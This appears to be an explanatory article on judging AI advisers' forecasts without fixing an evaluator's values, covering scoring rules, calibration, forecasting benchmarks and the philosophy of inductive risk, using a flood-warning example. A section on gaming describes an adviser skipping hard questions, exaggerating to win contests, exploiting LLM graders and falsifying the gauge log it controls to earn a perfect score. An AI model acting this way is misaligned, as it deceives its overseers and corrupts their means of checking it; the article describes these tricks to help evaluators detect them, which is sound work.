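# Evaluating AI advice without first writing down what outcomes the evaluator values

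## Kinds of advice, and what it means to leave values out of the test

An AI adviser is an AI system whose forecasts or recommendations people use to make decisions. Evaluating an adviser means finding out whether people should rely on its advice. The obvious method is to look at how things turn out for those who follow the advice, which requires the evaluator to say which results are good and how good they are. Meteorologists, economists and philosophers of science have long studied ways to judge advice without specifying this. For example, a forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on days that mostly stay dry is forecasting badly, whether or not the evaluator wants rain.

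The evaluator is the person or body that tests the adviser and decides whether to rely on it. A user is anyone who acts on the advice, and may also be the evaluator. Economists usually call the evaluator the principal and the adviser the agent or the expert.

Suppose a town lies behind a six-metre levee on a rising river. On Thursday the town council asks an AI adviser three questions. How likely is the river to pass six metres at the bridge by Sunday? What will happen if the town evacuates, and what will happen if it stays? Should it evacuate? The council is both the evaluator and a user. Every household and the hospital by the water are also users.

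### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and recommendations

The answer to the council's opening question is a forecast, which gives a probability for each possible outcome of a stated question. For example, the adviser might give a probability of 20 per cent to a flood and 80 per cent to the levee holding.

The question of whether to evacuate calls for conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what will happen if the town takes a given action. If the town stays, there is a 20 per cent chance that water traps people in their homes. If it evacuates, there is almost no chance of that, but it will certainly lose two days of trade.

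"Evacuate by Saturday noon" is a recommendation. It names an action but gives no probability. It depends on some weighing of lost trade against trapped people, which the council cannot see from the recommendation.

Chatbots seldom separate these kinds of advice. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, describes AI advice as reports that combine factual claims, conditional predictions, a proposed action, caveats and evidence. Separating them is useful because the council can compare the "20 per cent" forecast with what the river does on Sunday, but must decide what the evacuation was for before it can evaluate the advice to evacuate.

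Della Penna also separates three stages: advisers communicate, a principal chooses, and an institution evaluates the advice. A language model can carry out all three in a single prompt, which is convenient but makes it hard to audit afterwards what caused what. In the town, one system would advise on the flood, sound the sirens and review its own performance. The council is taking advice as long as it can reject the recommendation or combine it with other reports, but it has delegated the decision once the recommendation takes effect without a separate human choice.

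### Utility, and three ways of stating values

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for someone. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should take the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the council assigns 0 to a dry weekend at home, −10 to an evacuation whether or not it floods, and −100 to a flood with people at home.

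| Action | River passes six metres (20%) | Levee holds (80%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −100 | 0 | −20 |
| Evacuate | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The council should evacuate, although the levee will probably hold. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey does the same calculation for a skater deciding whether to try a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, which matches the town's odds. But an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, so the skater should try the ice.

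With these utilities, the council does better to evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent, the break-even probability known as its decision threshold. The hospital's threshold is higher because moving frail patients is itself dangerous. If the hospital assigns evacuation a utility of −30, its threshold is 30 per cent. When the forecast chance of a flood is 20 per cent, it is therefore right for the council to evacuate and for the hospital to stay.

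Jeffrey points out that, for a choice between two actions, such a calculation requires only the ratios of certain differences in utility. Evacuating leaves the council 90 points better off than staying if the flood comes, and 10 points worse off if it does not. That nine-to-one ratio is the only information about utilities the council needs, and it could have stated the ratio without putting a number on anything else. This becomes harder when there are a dozen evacuation plans, which differ in road deaths, looting and abandoned livestock as well as in lost trade.

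"Stating one's values" can mean at least three different things, and they ask very different amounts of the evaluator.

The most demanding approach is to write the utility function in advance. Before the flood season, the council would have to assign a number to every outcome that might matter, including those nobody has thought of yet.

The council could instead wait until the weekend is over and give the outcome a mark out of ten. It would then need to judge only the one outcome that happened, with the facts in front of it. But Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that rewarding an adviser by the evaluator's utility can fail when outcomes alter what the evaluator wants or whether the evaluator reports it honestly. For example, a council that faces an election after a drowning has a stake in the mark it gives.

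The least demanding task for the evaluator is to choose among the predicted outcomes the adviser presents. The council reads what is likely to happen if the town stays and if it leaves, then chooses between them. Hudson models the evaluator as someone who can rank any two predicted distributions of outcomes but never has to write the ranking down. Most people can do this for two or three options even if they could not write a utility function.

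An evaluator who tests forecasts without stating values doesn't write down a utility function or give marks out of ten. Someone still has to choose among the predicted outcomes, because the town has to act on Saturday.

### What makes a test value-neutral

A test of a forecast takes two inputs, the forecast and the outcome, and returns a score. The test is value-neutral if swapping the labels of the outcomes, in the forecast and in the record of what happened, leaves the score unchanged. In symbols, let *S*(*p*, *o*) be the score for forecast *p* when outcome *o* occurs. Let π be any reshuffling of the outcomes, and let π*p* be the forecast that gives to π(*o*) the probability that *p* gave to *o*. Then the test is value-neutral when

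*S*(π*p*, π(*o*)) = *S*(*p*, *o*)

for every forecast, every outcome and every reshuffling. Hudson calls a scoring rule with this property symmetric. Its importance, on Hudson's account, is that the evaluator can then do without preferences over all outcomes.

One crude penalty is the probability that the adviser gave to what did not happen. If the adviser gave a flood a 20 per cent chance and the flood came, the penalty is 0.8. If it gave dry weather a 20 per cent chance and the weekend was dry, the penalty is also 0.8. The test is value-neutral because it treats the two errors alike. If the council then decides that missed floods matter most to it and multiplies the penalty by nine whenever the river passes six metres, the penalty for the missed flood rises to 7.2 while the other stays at 0.8, so the score now includes the council's nine-to-one weighting.

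A symmetric score gives equal weight to both kinds of error, which is not obviously right for a user who minds floods far more than false alarms. The choice of question also involves a value judgment, because somebody decided that the river was worth asking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* reports Philip Kitcher's argument that there are endless truths nobody wants, such as the total number of offsides in a low-level football competition, and that only value judgments pick out the ones worth pursuing. The wording of a question can carry a judgment too. The encyclopedia presents an argument of Hilary Putnam's using the example "dangerous technology", a phrase that both describes and evaluates. "Will there be a dangerous flood?" has the same defect. "Will the river pass six metres at the bridge?" avoids it, because the answer can be checked without deciding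 what counts as dangerous.

The definition fits forecasts, and conditional forecasts for the action the town takes. It fits recommendations badly because they contain no probability to score. Hudson cites a scheme for rewarding recommendations, but it rewards the adviser in proportion to the evaluator's utility, so someone must specify that utility.

People want value-neutral tests partly because values are hard to write down, which Hudson counts among the famously difficult parts of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Users also differ, as the council and the hospital do, and sometimes nobody knows who they are. *Calibration and Approachability*, a set of Caltech lecture slides by Pomatto, contrasts two ways of dealing with forecasters. An employer can write a contract that pays for useful advice, or a tester can check the forecasts statistically against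 events. Statistical testing is for cases where a contract is impractical, the decision problem is not well defined, or the forecasts have no easily identifiable user. The slides give the US National Weather Service as an example of the last case, since it cannot know what each listener has at stake.

A written goal can also distort advice once it is used for scoring. Della Penna notes that economists who study performance measures predict that agents will optimise the measure rather than the objective behind it. If the council scores its adviser on flood deaths within the town limits, the adviser scores best by recommending an evacuation whenever it rains. A value-neutral score removes that incentive, but it is also a measure, and an adviser can game it in other ways.

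### Rudner, Jeffrey and the expert who only reports probabilities

Philosophers of science argued over whether experts can leave values out of their judgments long before anyone asked this about AI. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that they cannot. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statisticians make the same choice when they set a significance level, since the data don't determine whether it should be 5 per cent or 1 per cent. Rudner wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed it to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that no uncontrollable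 chain reaction would occur, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form.

An AI adviser that tells the town "the levee will hold" has done what Rudner described, using some threshold to turn a probability into a flat statement. There is evidence that language models set such thresholds badly. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) kept the tasks fixed and varied the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The models answered too often when the penalty was high and declined too often when it was low, and their choices were unstable near the confidence level at which they should have switched. These models were told the stakes, and an adviser that has to guess them is in a worse position.

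Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, but concluded that scientists should therefore stop accepting hypotheses. Consider the statement that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician may want the vaccine for children and a veterinarian may want it for pet monkeys, and the same probability can be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. Until someone specifies the action, we can't say how bad it would be to accept the statement wrongly. Always using the strictest standard does not help, because it is wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist either give both of them one probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each. The town's council and hospital are in the same position, so an adviser can serve both with the probability "20 per cent" but not with the statement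 "the levee will hold".

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20 per cent accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 20 per cent, and that accepting it still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and allowed that those difficulties might be fatal to it. Even if they were, he insisted, the view that scientists accept hypotheses would still fail.

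Later writers have argued for both sides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi placed the judgment in standards that a whole profession shares, such as the 5 per cent level, so that the individual scientist need not make it. An AI developer who fixes one level of confidence for every answer does much the same, and faces the problem Jeffrey raised with his physician and veterinarian. Heather Douglas found values at an earlier stage, in how scientists classify their evidence. In studies of rats exposed to dioxin, experts disagreed over which tissue samples were cancerous, and a cautious classification had to be weighed against the harm of underestimating the risk. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining the form in which they must report. If the town's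 warning system has only three colours, somebody has to decide which colour to use for 20 per cent. Gregor Betz replied that experts can avoid most such judgments by spelling out their uncertainty, in qualitative terms where precise probabilities are unavailable, and Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* has since defended Jeffrey again.

Rudner's regress matters less for someone testing an adviser than it does in the philosophy of science. The council can record the 20 per cent figure and compare it, along with many others, with what the river does, without having to accept that it is correct. Douglas's objection is harder to answer, since values may well have shaped the data and models that produced the figure. But if those values have pushed the forecasts away from the truth, comparing them with outcomes will tend to reveal it. An adviser that inflates its flood forecasts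 out of caution will, over enough weekends, predict more floods than occur. This check depends on being able to observe whether the floods happened.

### Sorting advice by its outcome

How much an evaluator can test without stating values depends on whether anyone will observe the outcome and whether the advice can change it. What the adviser tells the council won't change whether the river rises on Sunday, but it can change how many people are at home if it does, because people act on what they hear. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a trial with 2,302 participants in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the chatbot GPT-4o, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice.

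| Advice to the town | Will anyone observe the outcome? | Can the advice change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the river's height at the bridge on Sunday | Yes | No |
| Forecast of rainfall in the valley in 2080 | Not in time to judge the adviser | No |
| Published forecast of how many people the water will trap | Yes | Yes, if people leave because of it |
| Conditional forecasts for staying and for evacuating | Only for the action the town takes | Yes, by swaying which action the town takes |
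| Recommendation to evacuate | Yes if the town follows it, but never what staying would have brought | Yes |

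## Scoring forecasts that do not affect the outcome

A forecast of the river's height is the easiest kind of advice to test, because everyone will see the outcome and the advice can't change it. Weather forecasters have long had a procedure for scoring such forecasts, and the main tests of AI forecasters use it.

### Questions, deadlines and a baseline

The council starts by writing down its questions and the rules for settling them. "Will the gauge at the bridge read more than six metres at any time before midnight on Sunday?" is a good question if the rules also specify who reads the gauge and how to settle the question if the gauge breaks. The adviser must give its probability by a deadline, before anyone can know the answer. The council scores the forecast after the weekend and averages the scores over a season.

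The most common score is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. If the adviser reports probability *r*, and the outcome *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the Brier score is

(*r* − *o*)²

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. Both scores are penalties, so lower is better, and neither depends on which outcomes the evaluator values. The following example applies them to four weekends.

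| Forecast of a flood | Did the river pass six metres? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | No | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | Yes | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.73 |

These averages mean little without a baseline. Someone who reported 0.5 every weekend would have averaged 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic score. The adviser does better than this baseline on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score, because the logarithmic score penalizes the missed flood in the last row much more heavily. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite if an adviser gives zero probability to something that then happens.

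The base rate, the share of cases in which the event happened, is a harder baseline to beat. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) measures a forecaster's regret against someone who reports the base rate every time. If the river floods on one weekend in ten, that person's average Brier score is 0.09. An adviser that scores 0.08 adds very little, although its score looks excellent next to the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

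### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

A score is proper if an adviser expects to do best by reporting its true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose the adviser's own probability is *p* and it reports *r*. Its expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The adviser's report does not affect the first term of the second line, and the other term is zero only when *r* equals *p*, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

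The table shows the penalty an adviser should expect for each of three possible reports if it believes the probability of a flood is 0.2. Absolute error, the crude penalty introduced earlier, is the unsquared gap between the forecast and the outcome.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (honest) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.1825 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
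| 0 | 0.20 | Infinite | 0.20 |

Under absolute error, the adviser does best by reporting that a flood is impossible. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give the general reason in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. If the adviser believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r*, the expected absolute error is *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*). This is a straight line in *r*, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless *p* is exactly one half. Absolute error is value-neutral, but a council that used it would reward its adviser for hiding uncertainty.

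The Brier score can give an adviser only a weak incentive to be honest. If the adviser believes the probability is 0.20 but reports 0.15, its expected score worsens by only 0.0025. This penalty may not deter an adviser that gains something else from a more reassuring forecast, such as a developer's approval. The council would also need data from a great many weekends to detect the difference.

### The whole family of proper scores

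There are infinitely many proper scores, and one theorem describes them all. Kleinberg and colleagues credit it to Gneiting and Raftery (2007), and name Savage (1971) as one of the first to treat proper scores in general. It is easiest to picture with the sign flipped, so that the score is a reward. Let *G*(*p*) be the reward that an honest adviser expects when its probability is *p*. The score is proper exactly when *G* is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and the rewards are

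*S*(*r*, 1) = *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) if the event happens,

*S*(*r*, 0) = *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*) if it does not,

where *G*′ is the slope of *G*. (At a corner, where the graph has no single slope, any slope between those on either side will do.)

Suppose an adviser's probability is *p* but it reports *r*. Its expected reward is *G*(*r*) + (*p* − *r*)*G*′(*r*), which is the height at *p* of the tangent to the curve at *r*. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the adviser can't expect more than *G*(*p*), the expected reward for reporting honestly. If the curve has no straight stretches, every dishonest report has a strictly lower expected reward. The Brier score comes from *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), and the logarithmic score from *G*(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). By choosing a curve, the evaluator decides which errors the score penalizes most, and so which users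 it suits.

Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, keeps it proper. Other transformations may not, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in 2026 with ForecastBench, its public ranking of AI forecasters. The institute wanted a more readable number than the Brier score, so it introduced the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100, and one who always reports 0.5 scores 50. The institute announced that the index was strictly proper, but readers pointed out that it was not. For a single question, the square root undoes the squaring and leaves the absolute error. In their correction, Kučinskas and colleagues showed that the distortion shrinks quickly as questions accumulate. With ten independent questions that each have a true probability of 70 per cent, the best report is very close to 70 per cent. ForecastBench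 puts hundreds of questions to each system and takes the square root only after averaging, so the ranking is the same as under the Brier score.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

The best AI systems now answer ordinary forecasting questions about as well as the best people. For its *FutureEval* benchmark, the forecasting platform Metaculus holds a tournament every four months in which bots answer questions such as "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver globally in Q1 2026?" Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

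Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The team's score also depends heavily on which bots are in it, since a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals. In the spring round, Metaculus picked the bots that finished in the top ten of that season's leaderboard, which probably favours lucky bots a little as well as good ones.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who stood out for their accuracy in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In early 2026 the superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.086, adjusted for question difficulty, against 0.103 for the best AI systems. Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated that AI would draw level in spring 2027, but it did so by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading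 system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores statistically to compare them.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters on the main leaderboard can see the market's price, which is itself a probability. A simple baseline is to copy that price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated how this would score. On the Brier Index as of 11 August 2026, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions, the superforecasters scored 75.6, and copying the price would have scored 70.93. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. ForecastBench's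 own baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price, but only 51.5 when they did not, and a score of 51.5 is barely better than always reporting 0.5. An evaluator who looked only at the 68.1 would credit those models with accuracy that came from the market price.

Most users talk to general-purpose chatbots, not specialised forecasting systems. In November 2026, Alexander estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the general models were about six months behind the specialised ones.

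### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many questions people ask an adviser have a clear answer, and most tests of language models grade answers as right or wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading is part of why models confidently state falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

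If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, declining to answer never scores better than the best guess, however uncertain the model is. When the question asks for a day of the year, a random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. A developer who trains a model to do well on such benchmarks is therefore training it to guess.

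Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. Each question carries a confidence target *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer is correct with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent.

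This is the council's evacuation threshold in another form, and it raises the same difficulty about values. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but consider it impractical because harms differ between applications and users. They prefer to announce somewhat arbitrary targets. The evaluator can then check whether the model answers when it should at each of several targets, without deciding which target is right for anyone. Models may do poorly on this, since *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* found that they handled announced penalties badly.

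### Proper scores as training rewards

An adviser that states its confidence can say "1 in 365" and need not choose between bluffing and silence. Developers can train for this by using a proper score as the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did so with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards whatever earns more reward. The usual reward for question answering is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They had the model give an answer together with its confidence *q*, and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence:

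reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The first term is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With both terms, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and honestly reporting that likelihood.

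The logarithmic score does not work when added to a reward for correctness, although it is strictly proper. Its penalties are so large that, whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being correct, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence has a higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper score with bounded penalties avoids this problem if correctness is given enough weight.

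They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They deleted one or both of the necessary paragraphs from some questions so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were correct.

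| Test | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The mathematics rows come from separate training runs on mathematics problems. Rewarding calibrated confidence barely lowered accuracy in either subject. The reward also improved calibration far more than instructions did. When Damani and colleagues told the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

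The improvement carried over less well to unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on HotpotQA with the Brier penalty had a calibration error of 0.21. That was much lower than the 0.46 of the conventionally trained model or the 0.40 of the model before this training, but still large for anyone who has to act on the stated confidence. An evaluator should therefore test an adviser on the kind of question it will answer.

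### How an adviser can game a proper score

A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest reporting is the adviser's best strategy only when the adviser has to answer the question, only its expected score matters, and the outcome is recorded reliably. Any of these conditions can fail.

If the council averages only the forecasts it receives, the adviser can improve its average score, without knowing anything more, by skipping the weekends that are hard to forecast. An honest forecast of 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while an honest forecast of 0.05 has one of 0.0475. A sign of this is that the missing forecasts cluster where other forecasters were uncertain. According to Dominus, ForecastBench requires entrants to answer 95 per cent of the questions and enters 0.5 for each one they leave blank.

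It also adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's own Brier score on each market question, but this can overcorrect. Dominus found that when a question is harder for the market, the average forecaster's score worsens by only about two thirds as much as the market's. An average forecaster who can choose questions would therefore get a better adjusted score by skipping the easy ones. Having everyone answer the same questions deals with both problems.

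Contests give advisers a different reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose eleven advisers all think that a flood is 20 per cent likely, and a single prize goes to the best Brier score on that question. If all of them report 0.2, each has a one in eleven chance of the prize. If one reports 0 instead, it wins whenever there is no flood, which happens 80 per cent of the time. Its expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20, but its chance of winning rises from 9 to 80 per cent. A prize for first place transforms the score, as the square root in the Brier Index does, but departs much further from properness. To detect this kind of misreporting, the evaluator can look for extreme forecasts where other good forecasters are moderate, and for results that vary widely between contests. It is better to pay advisers according to their scores and ignore rank.

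Luck makes this worse when there are few questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster who adds substantial noise to perfect forecasts would beat the perfect forecaster 24 per cent of the time. A developer can also enter many versions of a system and advertise the luckiest. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that, with enough evaluations, some AI system would beat the human score by chance. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts. Dominus found that none of the 527 entries demonstrably beat the market price after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus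 defends using the uncorrected results for those two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

The council can test the adviser on past events without waiting for Sunday, but the adviser may already have the answer. Its training text may include reports of the flood, or its search tool may return an article written afterwards. Such an adviser gives confident, correct forecasts of events that surprised everyone at the time, and its accuracy drops sharply on events later than its training data. ForecastBench avoids this problem by using only questions about events that have not yet happened.

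Developers can still prepare for the type of question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that they now know the templates and data sources behind half the benchmark, which the superforecasters did not know in 2024. In July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard made up of only those questions. Practice may have helped, but the Forecasting Research Institute offers another explanation, which is that language models are especially well suited to looking up data and working out base rates. New types of question would help to distinguish between these explanations.

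Interference with the record is the hardest trick to catch. No scoring rule protects against it, because every rule takes the recorded outcome as given. If the council's adviser also runs the software that logs the gauge, it can forecast 0, log every reading as below six metres and get a perfect score whatever the river does. A forecast that changes the event itself is a separate problem, since the record is then accurate. The council can protect itself by settling questions from a source that the adviser cannot edit and by occasionally sending someone to check the river at the bridge. An adviser that is tampering will score suspiciously well on the questions whose records it can alter.

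A milder form of this arises whenever a language model does the grading, because the adviser can tailor its advice to the grader. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. The risk grows with longer written advice. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses students' reviews of one another's homework, where a language model simply asked to grade a review may score it higher for including made-up comments.

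The method they build on uses the language model for a narrower task. The model lists specific points from the instructors' own reviews, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct, and records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The method treats an unmentioned point as a forecast equal to the base rate, then scores all the forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Provided the language model reads the instructors' reviews correctly, a reviewer who knows nothing can't expect a better score than they would get by writing "I don't know".

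## Checking calibration, and how an ignorant adviser can pass

A Brier score measures how well the council's adviser forecasts overall. To learn whether it can take a forecast of 20 per cent at face value, the council also needs to check calibration. An adviser is calibrated if the event happens on a share *p* of the days to which the adviser gives a probability *p*.

### Comparing stated probabilities with frequencies

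The council sorts its records by the probability the adviser stated. For each probability *p* it counts the days, *n*ₚ, and the floods on those days, *m*ₚ. A calibrated adviser should have seen about *p* × *n*ₚ floods. Adding up the gaps gives the calibration error:

calibration error = Σₚ |*p* × *n*ₚ − *m*ₚ|

Suppose the council asks for a forecast every day of a 100-day wet season, and the river rises above six metres on 10 of those days.

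| Forecast | Days | Floods predicted | Floods that came | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The error is 4 days in 100, or 0.04 per forecast. Both gaps are in the same direction, so this adviser slightly overestimates the risk.

Human experts often do far worse. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65 per cent to rosy scenarios that came true 15 per cent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 per cent to bleak scenarios that came true 12 per cent of the time.

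An adviser that says 19.3 per cent one day and 20.1 per cent the next may never repeat a forecast, so the council has to group nearby forecasts into bins. Wide bins can hide errors. If the adviser says 5 per cent when the chance is 15 per cent, and equally often says 15 per cent when the chance is 5 per cent, it looks calibrated in a bin that runs from 0 to 20 per cent.

Narrow bins have the opposite fault. Each contains few days, so luck looks like error. If an honest adviser's forecasts are all correct and all close to 50 per cent, luck alone produces an expected gap of about 4 days when the council puts 100 days in one bin. If the council splits them into ten bins of ten days, the expected gaps add up to about 12 days.

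Sample size matters for the same reason. When the true chance of a flood is 20 per cent, the observed frequency over *n* days typically differs from it by √(0.16/*n*), which is 9 percentage points for 20 days, 4 for 100 days and 1 for 1,600 days. One season of forecasts therefore can't show whether the chance of a flood on days given "20 per cent" is 20 or 25 per cent.

The council should therefore fix its bins before it sees the outcomes. It can then estimate how much error to expect from luck by simulating flood outcomes many times from the adviser's own probabilities and computing the calibration error each time. If the real error is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the adviser is miscalibrated.

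### The adviser who always says 10 per cent

Suppose another adviser knows only that the river floods one day in ten, and forecasts a 10 per cent chance of a flood every day. Over 100 days it predicts 10 floods and 10 occur, so its calibration error is zero. It scores better on this measure than the adviser in the table, yet it gives the town the same forecast before a flood as before a dry day.

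The Brier score separates the two advisers. Write *f*ₚ for the share of days with forecast *p* that flooded, *f* for the share of all days that flooded, and *T* for the number of days. Then

Brier score = (1/*T*) Σₚ *n*ₚ(*p* − *f*ₚ)² − (1/*T*) Σₚ *n*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The first term is the calibration error again, with the gaps squared. The second term, which is subtracted, is the adviser's informativeness, meaning how well its forecasts sort the days into groups that flood more or less often than average. The last term is the base uncertainty, which depends on the river and not on the adviser. The formula is the usual split of a variance into parts within and between groups.

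| Adviser | Calibration (squared) | Informativeness | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 5% or 50% | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Always says 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that evaluators should test expertise by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. In their example it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. One who says 75 per cent before each wet day and 25 per cent before each dry day is miscalibrated but has a better score, 0.0625.

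They also show that an evaluator can easily repair miscalibration by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by the whole calibration term, whatever the weather, and keeps the information in the original forecasts. The same repair does not improve the score of someone who always says 10 per cent. Calibration still matters to users because it is equivalent to a guarantee against a certain kind of regret, as *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves.

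### Staying calibrated without knowing anything

The adviser who always says 10 per cent has to know the base rate, and will fail the check if the river starts flooding more often. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that an adviser can pass without knowing the base rate. By choosing its forecasts partly at random, it can stay calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, including one picked by an opponent who knows its method.

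Suppose the council uses a weaker check, comparing only the average forecast with the overall share of days that flooded. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes how an adviser can pass by exploiting its own record. The adviser says 100 per cent whenever its forecasts so far add up to fewer floods than have come, 0 per cent whenever they add up to more, and 50 per cent when the two are equal. This keeps the total of its forecasts close to the number of floods.

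That trick fails once the council sorts days by forecast, since an opponent could keep the river low on every day marked 100 per cent. Any predictable method also fails, because the opponent can send a flood whenever the forecast will be below 50 per cent and a dry day otherwise. Randomising works because the opponent must choose the weather before seeing the adviser's randomly drawn forecast.

Pomatto's slides give a version with only two forecasts, 25 and 75 per cent. The council accepts the 25 per cent forecasts if floods come on at most half of those days, and the 75 per cent forecasts if floods come on at least half. The adviser keeps two running totals:

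- *E*, the floods on "25 per cent" days minus half the number of such days
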